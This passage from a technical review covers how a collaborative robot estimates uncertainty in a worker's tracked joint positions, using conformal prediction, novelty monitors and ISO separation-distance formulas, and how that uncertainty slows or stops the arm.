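Thumm and colleagues estimate uncertainty from ordinary images and pass it through to the robot's controller. Their first network, adapted from the YOLO26 detector, marks 13 joints in the image from each of two cameras. It also gives each joint a covariance matrix, which describes how far the joint's true position may be from the marked point in each direction within the image. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026), which tested a similar network on points along airport runways, reports that YOLO26's built-in estimates of this uncertainty are uncalibrated. Thumm and colleagues do not rely on the size of these estimates, because they calibrate the final result.

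The next step, triangulation, converts each pair of image points into one point in space. Suppose two parallel cameras with a focal length of 1,000 pixels stand 1 metre apart, and the wrist is 3 metres away. If the network's sideways error in each image has a standard deviation of 5 pixels and the two errors are independent, the position in space has a standard deviation of about 11 mm sideways but 64 mm in depth. The uncertainty is therefore a long, thin ellipsoid that points towards the cameras. If the robot stands between the cameras and the worker, most of the error is in the estimated distance between the robot and the worker, which matters most for safety.

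The two errors are often correlated, for example when a loose sleeve makes the wrist appear too far to the right in both images. With a correlation of 0.5, the depth error falls to 45 mm and the sideways error rises to 13 mm. Thumm and colleagues estimate such correlations from calibration recordings, then calculate the covariance in space with a linear formula like the one metrologists use for sensor errors.

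### Predicting the next 0.4 seconds

A second network receives the last 50 poses, which cover 2 seconds at 25 frames per second, and predicts the next 10. It also receives the covariance of each joint, so it can predict a wider spread of positions for a wrist that was poorly visible to the cameras.

The accuracy of a movement forecast depends on the quality of the input. In *Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni (2026) trained networks to forecast three joint angles of a simulated arm during reaching movements. The average error was 0.01 to 0.04 radians with clean data, and 0.20 to 0.31 radians when they added trajectories with 10 and 30 per cent noise. For a hand 600 mm from the shoulder, a shoulder error of 0.01 radians shifts the predicted position of the hand by 6 mm, and an error of 0.25 radians shifts it by 150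 mm. The errors with added noise probably exaggerate the effect of poor input, because the test trajectories came from the same noisy collection and no network can forecast random noise. Bulanti and colleagues conclude that a predictor's uncertainty estimate should increase when sensing gets worse, so that the robot can keep a larger margin.

Thumm and colleagues trained and tested their system on Human3.6M, a public collection of indoor motion-capture recordings. The table shows the average error per joint in millimetres when the second network received exact poses.

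| Prediction | After 80 ms | After 160 ms | After 320 ms | After 400 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person stays still | 23.8 | 44.4 | 76.1 | 88.2 |
| Network before uncertainty training | 16.5 | 23.1 | 48.4 | 62.4 |
| Final network | 22.0 | 30.7 | 56.1 | 69.4 |
| SiMLPe, an earlier network | 9.6 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 57.3 |

Learning to predict the scatter made the predicted positions 5 to 8 mm less accurate. After 80 milliseconds, the final network is hardly better than assuming that the person doesn't move. Thumm and colleagues suggest that their errors are larger than SiMLPe's because they predict 13 joints, while earlier studies usually averaged over 22. The different number of joints also affects the comparison with assuming that the person doesn't move.

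### Calibrating the size of the region

The predicted scatter may be too small or too large, and its errors may not follow a normal distribution. Conformal prediction corrects its size using recordings kept out of training. The result is a conformal prediction set, a region that contains the true position with a chosen probability. For each calibration example, Thumm and colleagues calculate the score

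$$s = \frac{\|p-\hat p\|}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}}$$

where $p$ is the joint's true position, $\hat p$ is the predicted position and $C$ is the predicted covariance matrix. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, is the variance in the most uncertain direction, so $s$ is the error measured in standard deviations. If the region may miss the true position in a share $\epsilon$ of cases, they sort the $n$ scores in increasing order and take the one at position

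$$\lceil (1-\epsilon)(n+1)\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Let $q$ be this score. The prediction set is a sphere around $\hat p$ with radius $q\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(C)}$.

Suppose there are nine calibration scores: 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.1 and 3.0. For a probability of 80 per cent, $q$ is the score at position $0.8 \times 10 = 8$, which is 2.1. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 20 mm for a clearly visible wrist and 60 mm for a half-hidden one, the spheres have radii of 42 mm and 126 mm. As with the earlier ranking rule for $k$, a new score could fall in any of ten places among the nine, and in eight of them it is no larger than 2.1.

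Thumm and colleagues chose a probability of 99.99 per cent, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. A camera records that many frames in under seven minutes, but the frames are far from independent. The system has a separate $q$ for each of the 13 joints at each of the 10 future times, so it produces 130 spheres per prediction. A sphere takes up more space than the thin ellipsoid inside it, but a computer can check a sphere for collisions faster.

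The probability has to apply to positions in metres. Thumm and colleagues cite earlier research that calibrated sets of forecast poses in a network's internal coordinates, with a target of containing the true pose 95 per cent of the time. When converted to physical space, the sets contained it only 79.3 per cent of the time.

### Spheres half as wide as the worst case

The usual alternative is to assume worst-case motion. Thumm and colleagues modelled this as a calibrated sphere around each joint's current position that expands at 2 metres per second. The table compares the results on a person whose recordings they had not used for training or calibration. The last column converts the median volume into a radius.

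| Method | Joint positions outside their sphere | Median volume | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case motion | 0.0005% | 0.686 m³ | 0.55 m |
| Conformal, separate $q$ for each joint and time | 0.016% | 0.090 m³ | 0.28 m |
| Conformal, one $q$ for the whole prediction | 0.0001% | 0.413 m³ | 0.46 m |
| Predicted scatter without calibration | 0.68% | 0.011 m³ | 0.14 m |

The conformal spheres have 7.6 times less volume than the worst-case spheres and about half the radius, which matters more for keeping a distance. The typical reduction of 27 cm is considerable at a shared bench. Without calibration, the spheres missed 68 times as many positions as the target of 0.01 per cent allowed, which is strong evidence that the network's estimate of its scatter is too small to use directly.

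The calibrated spheres also had 1.6 times as many misses as intended. The calibration and test recordings came from different people, which could explain the excess. Chance could also explain it, because the test examples overlapped heavily. A single $q$, chosen so that all 130 spheres hold at once, avoided most of the misses but made some spheres very large. The largest 5 per cent had a radius of at least 1.15 metres (a volume of 6.4 cubic metres).

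Thumm and colleagues excluded every recording in which a body part moved faster than 2 metres per second, because the worst-case model assumes that no body part exceeds that speed. The results therefore don't cover faster movements, such as a worker snatching a hand back or lunging for a falling tool.

A miss rate of 0.016 per cent is also an average over all joints, times and frames. Thumm and colleagues put the probability that at least one of the 130 spheres misses its joint at 1.3 per cent per prediction. Misses may cluster in difficult frames. If a hand were hidden in 1 per cent of frames and all misses occurred there, the miss rate in those frames would be 1.6 per cent. Conformal prediction in this form controls only the overall average, so it does not rule out such clustering.

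### New workers and changed conditions

The calculation of $q$ assumes that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. In practice, the new frame has to be like another draw from the calibration recordings. This assumption can fail if a worker reaches faster than the person in those recordings, wears gloves or sits instead of standing, or if someone has knocked the camera out of position.

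Suppose a new worker's errors are 50 per cent larger than the calibration errors, but the network predicts the same scatter. The nine scores in the example then rise by half, and a limit of 2.1 covers only six of them instead of eight. High probabilities are even more sensitive to larger errors. If the errors are normally distributed and equally large in all directions, a 20 per cent increase raises the miss rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 470. The calibration set for Human3.6M consisted of half the recordings of one person, which is a narrow basis for claiming a probability of 99.99 per cent across a workforce.

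Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, tested conformal ranges for human motion on nine combinations of dataset and test procedure, including three datasets recorded for human-robot interaction. They aimed for 95 per cent coverage of each coordinate. That is far too low for a safety function, because if the errors in a joint's three coordinates were independent, at least one coordinate would fall outside its range 14 per cent of the time. They also drew the calibration and test examples at random from the same recordings, so the two groups were alike and the test didn't show how well the method works for a new person. They warn that the measured coverage isn't guaranteed if successive examples depend on one another or conditions change.

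Their network also produces a warning signal from a single run:

$$\kappa = 1 + \phi^\top \Lambda^{-1}\phi$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of features that the network's last layer receives, and $\Lambda$ summarises the features from training. $\kappa$ grows when the features point in a direction that was rare in training. On Human3.6M, the tenth of forecasts with the highest $\kappa$ had 1.79 times the average error. Discarding them reduced the average error by about 9 per cent, and the remaining forecasts still accounted for 82 per cent of the total error.

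Thumm and colleagues' system uses a gradient-based monitor to flag unfamiliar images for both of its networks. The monitor takes the derivative of a network's output with respect to its weights, whereas a robustness check uses the derivative with respect to the pixels. Training determines some combinations of weights precisely and others hardly at all. If the output for a new image depends strongly on the poorly determined combinations, the monitor flags the image.

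The monitor separated the usual images from photographs of tigers with an AUROC of 0.998, and normal movements from movements with shuffled frames with an AUROC of 0.986. These are easy tests, since a tiger differs from the usual images much more than a worker wearing gloves would. The monitor was much less useful for finding mistakes. It removed only 2 of the 436 predictions in which at least one joint left its sphere.

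Thumm and colleagues set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged about 10 per cent of normal inputs. Stopping after every flagged frame would make the robot nearly useless, because each prediction depends on 50 frames, and even if the monitor flagged only 5 per cent of frames, 92 per cent of predictions would have at least one flagged frame in their history. The system therefore replaces a flagged pose with the pose it had predicted for that moment, and accepts a new prediction only if the last three poses came from real images. Otherwise it continues with the old prediction, which runs out after at most 0.4 seconds.

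On the test recordings, this reduced the share of unusable pose histories from 16.6 to 12.6 per cent but increased the average error from 54 to 55 mm. The system still accepted a new prediction in only 75 per cent of time steps. The conformal calibration did not include reused predictions, so the 99.99 per cent target does not apply to them.

### From spheres to a moving robot

A safety controller called SARA shield receives the spheres. It connects neighbouring joints, such as the elbow and wrist, with a capsule and adds the thickness of the body part. The capsule grows at 2 metres per second between predicted times and after the last one. Before each movement, the controller plans one step of the intended path followed by braking to a standstill. The arm carries out this plan only if doing so would not bring it into contact with any capsule before it stops. Otherwise, it follows the last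 plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

The vision system took 66 milliseconds to process each frame on a powerful desktop computer, including 45 milliseconds for the two monitors. A new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, so a computer that processed one frame at a time would have to skip some. A hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 132 millimetres during the calculation. The delay also uses up part of the 0.4-second prediction, leaving about 0.33 seconds for the arm to stop before the capsules have to grow at the worst-case speed.

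Thumm and colleagues then tried the system on a real robot arm, using one depth camera instead of the two colour cameras. The arm stopped before the person could reach it in every case they tested, but they do not report the number of cases or the share of joints that stayed inside their spheres. The coverage measured with two colour cameras may not hold for a depth camera, which makes different errors. The system also assumes that exactly one person is present, so it does not account for a second person leaning across the bench.

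### Limbs that seem to change length

Constructing a conformal set requires recordings with known joint positions, which usually means using a motion-capture studio. Baek avoids this by applying the conserved-quantity method to the body. A thigh or an upper arm has a constant length, so any change in its measured length is an error. In the experiment, a person emptied two boxes while a robot arm moved between them. Cameras and the OpenPose network located 25 joints in 10,800 frames over 6 minutes.

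The average uncertainty was 4.2 per cent for the collarbones, 15.7 per cent for the arms, 20.2 per cent for the spine and 23.6 per cent for the thighs. If these percentages refer to the length of each segment, the measured length of a 400 mm thigh varied by about 94 mm. Baek does not report how many dangerous approaches the system detected or missed, so the experiment doesn't show whether this estimate is good enough to protect the person.

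The check can also miss large errors. If the network places a whole arm 200 mm too far from the robot, every segment keeps its length. If it misplaces only the wrist, by 100 mm at a right angle to a 250 mm forearm, the measured forearm length grows by just 19 mm. Changes in length can expose an unreliable frame, but constant lengths are weak evidence that the position is right. However, the check works on people the robot has never recorded before.

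### Disturbing the image and measuring the spread

The robustness methods described for labels carry over to coordinates with one change. A small movement of the output is normal, so the condition needs a permitted distance instead of an unchanged answer. For joint $j$, it becomes

$$\|f_j(x)-f_j(x_0)\| \le \eta_j$$

for every permitted disturbance $x$ of the image $x_0$, where $f_j$ is the estimated position and $\eta_j$ is a limit in millimetres.

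An engineer can again run the network on altered copies of the current images, this time measuring how much the position estimates for each joint vary. *POCO* (2023), a paper on confidence in human pose and shape estimates, lists this as an established family of methods. With two cameras, an engineer should apply the same lighting change to both images but draw the camera noise separately for each. After triangulation, the wrist estimates might have a standard deviation of 15 mm and the elbow estimates 6 mm.

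This spread has the right unit, but its size needs calibration too. The conformal method can supply it, because any measure of scatter can take the place of the network's predicted covariance. If the spread is $v$, the score could be

$$s = \frac{\|p-\hat p\|}{\sqrt{v^2+v_0^2}}$$

where $v_0$ is a fixed minimum, such as 20 mm. Without the minimum, a hidden wrist that the network placed at the same wrong point in every copy would get a sphere of almost zero size. With $v = 15$ mm and $q = 4$, the radius is $4 \times 25 = 100$ mm. Hidden wrists in the calibration recordings would raise $q$ and enlarge every sphere, including those around clearly visible joints.

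Speed is another obstacle. Thumm and colleagues' first network takes 13 milliseconds per time step, so running ten disturbed copies one after another would take 132 milliseconds. Processing several copies at once would reduce that time, but predicting a covariance needs no extra runs.

Proofs are also possible for coordinates, though so far for simpler objects than people. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that finds 23 points on a parked aeroplane, from which a geometric calculation gives the plane's position and orientation. The researchers worked out how far each point could shift in the image before the final position became unacceptable. They treated every pixel as a separate class, so that an ordinary verifier could check that the highest-scoring pixel stayed within the permitted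 area. The disturbances they considered were all possible blends of an original image with altered versions of it.

Such blends represent changes in brightness exactly, but they model a moving person poorly, because a blend of two arm positions shows two half-transparent arms instead of one arm in between. The geometric calculation also needs an object with a fixed shape, such as an aeroplane, but a worker bends at every joint.

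Researchers have tested human pose networks on disturbed images for years, but mainly to compare their accuracy. *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness* (2021) applied 15 kinds of disturbance at five strengths to three collections of photographs, one of which contains 13,360 heavily obscured people. *PoseBench* (2024) tested 60 pose networks for people and animals under 10 kinds of disturbance, including blur, noise, poor lighting and masked areas. These benchmarks can help an engineer choose a network and a set of disturbances. However, they use labelled photographs and do not test whether the variation in a network's predictions across disturbed copies of a single frame predicts its error on that frame.

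No published study appears to have disturbed live images of people near a working robot, measured the resulting spread in each joint's estimated position in millimetres, and compared that spread with the true error. Baek tested the robustness check only on digits and traffic signs, and writes that it needs further study before it suits applications that involve people. A useful experiment would record several workers with cameras and motion capture at the same time, include gloves, glare and partly hidden hands, and keep some workers out of the calibration. It should also include the network's predicted covariance as a baseline, since disturbing the image is worth the extra computing time only if it reveals dangerous errors that the covariance does not reveal.

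## Turning uncertainty into slower motion or a stop

Whichever method estimates the uncertainty in a wrist's position, the controller has to use it to set the robot's speed. An existing industrial procedure, speed and separation monitoring, slows or stops the robot to keep a required distance from people. That distance depends on how far the person and the robot could each move before the robot stops, and the position uncertainty adds to it.

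### The required distance

The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ is the time the robot needs to brake, and $S_s$ is the distance it covers while braking. $C$ is the intrusion allowance, how far a body part can enter the monitored area before the sensor detects it. $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ are the position uncertainties of the person and the robot.

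Suppose the arm at the bench moves at 1 metre per second, reacts after 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s | 0.64 m |
| Robot's travel during the reaction time | 1.0 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| Robot's stopping distance | half of 1.0 m/s × 0.3 s | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion allowance | chosen for the sensor | 0.10 m |
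| Person's position uncertainty | from the vision system | 0.05 m |
| Robot's position uncertainty | from the joint sensors | 0.005 m |
| Total | | about 1.05 m |

If a sleeve hides the wrist and the uncertainty in the person's position rises from 0.05 to 0.20 metres, the required distance rises to about 1.20 metres. An arm 1.10 metres from the wrist, which could have kept its speed before, would then have to slow down.

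The person's travel is the largest term, so the required distance depends heavily on the assumed speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that ISO 13855 sets this speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2.0 for a reaching hand or arm. At 2.0, the required distance in the example is 1.21 metres even with the smaller uncertainty. A camera also needs its own intrusion allowance. The allowance the paper gives is for a light curtain, a row of light beams that a person interrupts. It is $8(d-14)$ millimetres, where $d$ is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects, or 128 mm for $d = 30$.

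Delay adds more to the required distance than most position errors do. Another 0.1 seconds of reaction time adds 0.26 metres, because the person and the arm both keep moving. If a slower computer adds 0.35 seconds to the reaction time and the position uncertainty grows by 0.10 metres, the required distance in the example rises by 1.01 metres to about 2.06 metres, and the delay accounts for 0.91 metres of that increase.

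*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 moved the formulas from the technical specification into its Annex L. ISO's contents list (2025) marks this annex as normative, so anyone claiming to meet the standard has to follow it. Hartmann and colleagues also say the rules on speed and separation monitoring are now significantly more detailed, so designers of real installations should take the exact terms from the annex.

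ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 by date, so only that edition applies. The 2024 edition has a new formula, which the trade publication Motion and Mechatronics gives as $S = (K \times T) + D_{DS} + Z$, with a minimum of 100 mm. $K$ is the approach speed, $T$ the total stopping time, $D_{DS}$ an allowance for reaching past the protective device and $Z$ a supplement. The 2024 edition also covers separation distances that change while the machine is running.

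### Adding or subtracting the uncertainty

Uncertainty should always make the robot more careful. The controller therefore subtracts it from a measured distance and adds it to a measured speed:

$$d - u_d \ge d_{\min}, \qquad v + u_v \le v_{\max}$$

If a hand approaches at 1.2 metres per second with an uncertainty of 0.3 metres per second, the controller should add the uncertainty and plan for 1.5 metres per second. The hand could then travel 0.60 metres in 0.4 seconds. Subtracting the uncertainty by mistake would give 0.36 metres.

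Baek and Kröger write one condition for both speed and distance, $a \pm u_a \le \lambda_a$, where $\lambda_a$ is the safety limit. This is correct for speed with a plus sign, but the inequality is the wrong way round for distance, because a situation would count as safe when the person is closer than the limit.

The controller should also count the position uncertainty, $Z_d$, only once. Suppose the measured distance is 1.20 metres and the uncertainty is 0.20 metres. The controller can compare 1.20 metres with the full requirement of 1.195 metres, or subtract the uncertainty from the measurement and compare 1.00 metre with 0.995 metres, the requirement without $Z_d$. The arm may continue either way. Comparing 1.00 metre with 1.195 metres would count the uncertainty twice and slow the arm unnecessarily.

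This mistake is easy to make because the meaning of $C$ varies. In the formula above it is the intrusion allowance, but in *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) it is the uncertainty of the perception system. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the smallest permitted distance, which also allows for errors in predicting the person's movement. An engineer who copies that paper's value of 0.25 metres and then adds $Z_d$ may count the same error twice.

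### When the label is in doubt

A doubtful class label can't go into the formula, because a score of 0.6 for "person" is not a distance. Multiplying the required distance by the probability that the object is a person doesn't work either. At a probability of 10 per cent, the result is about 0.1 metres, which is far too short for a person and unnecessary for a box.

The controller needs a separate rule that replaces the doubtful label with the most dangerous plausible one. If the network can't distinguish a hand from a glove lying on the bench, the robot acts as if a person is present. A depth camera can still measure the distance to the object, and the formula then applies as usual. If the network can't identify the tool in the gripper, the robot acts as if the tool has a blade.

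This rule works only when the network detects an object. If the network misses a worker completely, it outputs no uncertain label, so a laser scanner or another sensor has to detect objects without classifying them.

### Replacing doubtful values

*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes software components that sit between a network and the part of the system that uses its output. An uncertainty supervisor receives a value and its uncertainty, and substitutes the worst case if the uncertainty exceeds a fixed limit. A safety margin selector receives a distribution and chooses a value with an acceptably small chance of being wrong in the dangerous direction. Both have adaptive versions that change the acceptable uncertainty to suit the situation.

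Groß and colleagues tested these patterns in a simulated vehicle convoy. The following vehicle has to keep enough distance in case the one ahead brakes hard, and how hard that vehicle can brake depends on road friction. Without an estimate of this friction, the follower has to assume the highest possible value. The table shows the average distance required.

| Method | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.8 s |
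|---|---|---|
| Always assume the worst case | 14.7 m | 33.4 m |
| One uncertainty fixed in advance | 13.7 m | 32.4 m |
| Uncertainty supervisor | 12.6 m | 31.3 m |
| Adaptive uncertainty supervisor | 12.3 m | 31.0 m |
| Safety margin selector | 10.6 m | 29.3 m |
| Adaptive safety margin selector | 10.4 m | 29.0 m |

Using the whole distribution shortened the distance by about 2 metres compared with the supervisor, while adapting the limit shortened it by only about 0.3 metres. The best pattern shortened it by 4.3 metres at either reaction time, but the slower reaction added 18.7 metres to the distance in every row.

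The simulated network's uncertainty estimates were exact, which is not true of any real network. With a less accurate friction estimate and a strict limit, some patterns did no better than the worst-case assumption. Groß and colleagues also leave open how to treat uncertainties that are correlated over time, such as when a hand stays hidden behind a box.

At the bench, a margin selector might receive a measured distance of 1.20 metres with a standard deviation of 40 mm. If the errors are normally distributed and it allows a one-in-a-million chance that the person is closer than assumed, it subtracts 190 mm and passes on 1.01 metres. Allowing ten times that chance, one in 100,000, reduces the margin by only 19 mm, to 171 mm. A supervisor would instead accept or reject the whole measurement. If it rejected the measurement, it could assume that the hand has moved towards the robot at 2 metres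 per second since the last reliable frame.

Adaptive limits can also be misused. Groß and colleagues cite ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, which has a rule against dividing operation into situations so narrow that each seems to need less protection. An engineer could do the same by setting a separate limit for every step of an assembly task.

### Propagated uncertainty on a real arm

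Baek and Kröger tested whether a robot could calculate such an uncertainty while moving. They used the Monte Carlo method described earlier, with 100,000 trials, to calculate how errors in the camera and the arm's speed affected the estimated position. In a simulation, a camera tracked a red patch on the end of a robot arm for 6,000 frames at each of three speeds. They then repeated the test with a real arm and a printed marker, recording 900 frames at each speed. The arm's own sensors supplied the true position.

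| Setting | Slowest speed | Middle speed | Fastest speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 6.3% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Real arm with a marker | 9.1% | 10.3% | 11.0% |

The figures show how far the calculated uncertainty differed from the uncertainty Baek and Kröger derived from the true position. They attribute the difference in the simulation to the size of the red patch and to blur. On the real arm, the uncertainty rose where the arm changed direction.

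Agreement to within about 10 per cent is encouraging for such a simple calculation, but it doesn't show how often the true position lay outside the calculated range. Even at the 95 per cent confidence that Baek and Kröger state, one position in 20 would lie outside it.

In the other real setting, described earlier, a person worked beside the arm while cameras tracked the person's joints. Baek and Kröger connected the calculation to the arm's control interface so the arm stopped when the safety limit was violated. They do not report how many stops occurred in either setting or how many were necessary. The experiments therefore show that the signal can control an arm, but they do not measure how well it protects a person.

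Baek and Kröger conclude that the uncertainty in tracking people must fall by at least two orders of magnitude to satisfy ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related control systems. If the measured length of a thigh varies by 94 mm, that variation would have to fall below 1 mm. It is easier to include the 94 mm in the separation formula, so that the robot keeps that much further away, but it is hard to prove that larger errors are rare enough.

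### Searching for rare collisions in simulation

An engineer also needs to know which combinations of delay and distance error lead to a collision. *Uncertainty-aware Risk Assessment of Robotic Systems via Importance Sampling* (Baek, Huck and colleagues, 2023) simulates three workplaces. In scenario A, a person approaches an arm with a distance sensor at its tip. In scenario B, a person and a robot reach for the same objects on a conveyor belt. In scenario C, a mobile robot with a laser scanner meets a person in a warehouse. The mobile robot stops when the person comes too close, while the other two robots move out of the way.

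The researchers delayed the robot's reaction by up to nine simulation steps. They also added an error to the measured distance, and part of that error grew with the person's speed. They ran 2,500 combinations per scenario and compared the force of each collision with the limit for the affected part of the body.

As expected, larger errors and delays generally made dangerous events more likely. The detailed figures are less useful. Baek and colleagues report that a dangerous event always occurred once the delay exceeded 4 seconds, but elsewhere they discuss delays of 0.08 and 0.09 seconds. Their table of collision probabilities contains negative numbers, so engineers can't use it to set a tolerance.

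The study's second part deals with rare events. If a dangerous combination occurs once in 10,000 runs, 3,000 random runs will probably not include it. Importance sampling deliberately draws such combinations more often and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is the real probability density of a combination $x$ and $q(x)$ is the density used for drawing it, each result receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

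If the engineer draws the dangerous combination in half of the 3,000 runs, each of those runs has a weight of $0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002$. If 600 of them end in a collision and no other runs do, the estimated collision probability is $600 \times 0.0002/3000$, or 4 in 100,000.

Baek and colleagues first used some of their samples to find where dangerous combinations occur. They divided the range of possible values into a grid, counted the dangerous samples in each cell, and drew the remaining samples mainly from the cells with the highest counts. They did ten runs per scenario, with 3,000 samples in each. The table shows the variance of the error in the resulting estimates.

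| Scenario | Ordinary random sampling | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| A: robot arm | 0.000034 | 0.000028 |
| B: conveyor belt | 0.00013 | 0.00038 |
| C: mobile robot | 0.0016 | 0.00074 |

The variance fell by 18 per cent in scenario A and by 54 per cent in scenario C, where doubling the number of ordinary samples would have had about the same effect. In scenario B it almost tripled. The researchers explain that the dangerous region there was large, so ordinary sampling already covered it well, while the grid underestimated its size. An engineer should therefore try ordinary sampling first and use importance sampling only if ordinary sampling finds few dangerous runs. Neither method can find a danger that the simulation leaves out, such as a glove that the network has never seen.

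### Slowing gradually or in steps

Once the required distance is known, the simplest response is for the robot to stop whenever a person is closer than that. If the robot slows down earlier, it can often avoid stopping. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a robot that keeps its normal speed until a person enters a warning field, then slows in proportion to the remaining distance, and stops when the person reaches an inner protective field.

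To check such a rule, an engineer can solve the separation formula for the robot's speed. In the version that Parma and colleagues give,

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_sT_r)^2 - 2a_s(C-d)} - a_sT_r - v_h$$

where $d$ is the current distance, $a_s$ is the robot's braking deceleration and $C$ is the smallest permitted distance. Parma and colleagues set $v_h = 1.6$ metres per second, $T_r = 0.15$ seconds, $a_s = 2.5$ metres per second squared and $C = 0.25$ metres. The table shows the resulting speed limits, with and without a further 0.15 metres of position uncertainty.

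| Measured distance | Highest speed | With 0.15 m more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.01 m/s | Stop |
| 0.8 m | 0.36 m/s | 0.19 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 0.56 m/s | 0.41 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s | 0.89 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.30 m/s |

The extra uncertainty reduces the speed limit by about half at 0.8 metres but by only 8 per cent at 2 metres. The limit rises steeply with distance and then flattens, so a straight ramp between two points on the curve stays below it. With these values, a ramp from a standstill at 0.49 metres to 1 metre per second at 1.48 metres is safe throughout.

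Many real installations change the robot's speed in fixed zones or steps instead of continuously, according to Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025) in *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their simulated example, the robot stands still when a person is within 1.2 metres, then runs at 25 per cent of its normal speed up to 1.5 metres, 50 per cent up to 1.9 metres, 75 per cent up to 2.4 metres, and full speed beyond that. They estimate that current tracking systems have errors of up to a few centimetres. When a person stands 1.9 metres away, such an error can make the robot switch repeatedly between 50 and 75 per cent speed. If the speed instead rose linearly from zero to normal over one metre, a 3 cm error would change it by only 3 per cent of normal speed. An engineer who prefers steps can reduce the switching by requiring a slightly larger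 distance for speeding up than for slowing down.

When a signal is not a distance, as with a score margin, the engineer can set two thresholds, one for slowing and one for stopping. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this for a surgical robot whose force sensor can lose some of its optical channels. With four of the eight channels missing, 69 per cent of the readings fell below the lower uncertainty threshold, and 98.5 per cent of those were accurate enough. 82 per cent fell below the upper threshold, and 92.3 per cent of those were accurate enough, so only about 59 per cent of the readings between the two thresholds were accurate enough.

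The robot's slower mode has to remain safe when perception is wrong. At the bench, lowering the speed from 1 to 0.25 metres per second shortens the braking time from 0.3 to 0.075 seconds, so the person has less time to approach before the arm stops. The required distance for the slow arm is 0.62 metres even with a position uncertainty of 0.20 metres, compared with 1.05 metres for the fast arm with an uncertainty of 0.05 metres.

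### The cost of false stops

A robot that checks 30 frames a second checks 108,000 frames an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 108 false alarms an hour. How much they disrupt the work depends on how the robot responds.

| Response to each false alarm | Time lost per alarm | Time lost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter speed for half a second | 0.4 s | 41 s |
| Stop and restart automatically | 3 s | 5.4 minutes |
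| Stop until a worker presses a button | 30 s | 54 minutes |

Even justified stops can greatly reduce the work a robot completes when the rules are very cautious. Parma and colleagues compared controllers over 15,000 simulated seconds. A controller that followed the speed formula above completed 41 laps, while one that also used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and robot completed 789. The second controller could also leave its path to avoid the person, so prediction alone doesn't explain the difference. It reached only 93 per cent of its target points. In a test on a real arm, it sometimes moved towards the person when the predicted distance was below the minimum, because the arm could not reverse quickly enough.

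Requiring several bad frames in a row reduces false stops, but often by less than expected, because a flickering lamp, for example, usually affects several frames. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in nine hours. If each false alarm instead has an even chance of continuing into the next frame, the 108 alarms form about 54 separate incidents, 27 of which last at least two frames.

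Waiting for a second frame takes 33 milliseconds, in which the person and the arm can move up to 87 mm closer together. Requiring both frames to be flagged can also let real errors through. If the monitor flags a real error on 80 per cent of frames, independently each time, it flags both of the first two frames in only 64 per cent of cases.

The robot can avoid most of this delay by starting to brake at the first bad frame and deciding later whether to stop completely. Slowing from 1 to 0.25 metres per second takes 0.225 seconds, during which the camera captures six more frames. If those frames are good, the robot speeds up again; otherwise it keeps braking and stops in the same distance as if it had committed to a full stop at the first bad frame.

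### Restarting, and failure of the monitor

If the robot stops at 1.05 metres and restarts at 1.06, ordinary measurement noise will make it start and stop repeatedly. A more sensible rule might require a distance of 1.20 metres and 30 good frames in a row before the robot restarts. The robot should also accelerate gently. Parma and colleagues limit how quickly their controller can return to normal speed, and with their settings the return takes at least a second.

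Automatic restarting is reasonable after a brief disturbance if the robot can detect that the person has moved away. If the person has disappeared from view, a run of low-uncertainty frames may only show an empty bench. In that case, a worker should check the area and press a reset button. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 defines restart interlocks, which block a restart until someone resets the system, and monitored standstill, in which a safety function checks that a stationary robot stays still. The 2011 edition did not explicitly define either.

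Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, warns that halting a robot midway through an action can create new risks, and recommends interrupting it at random points to test what it does. At the bench, an arm might stop while pressing a part against someone's hand, or while holding a heavy part that slips when the gripper loses power. For each stage of the task, the engineer has to decide whether the arm should stay where it is, release its grip or move away.

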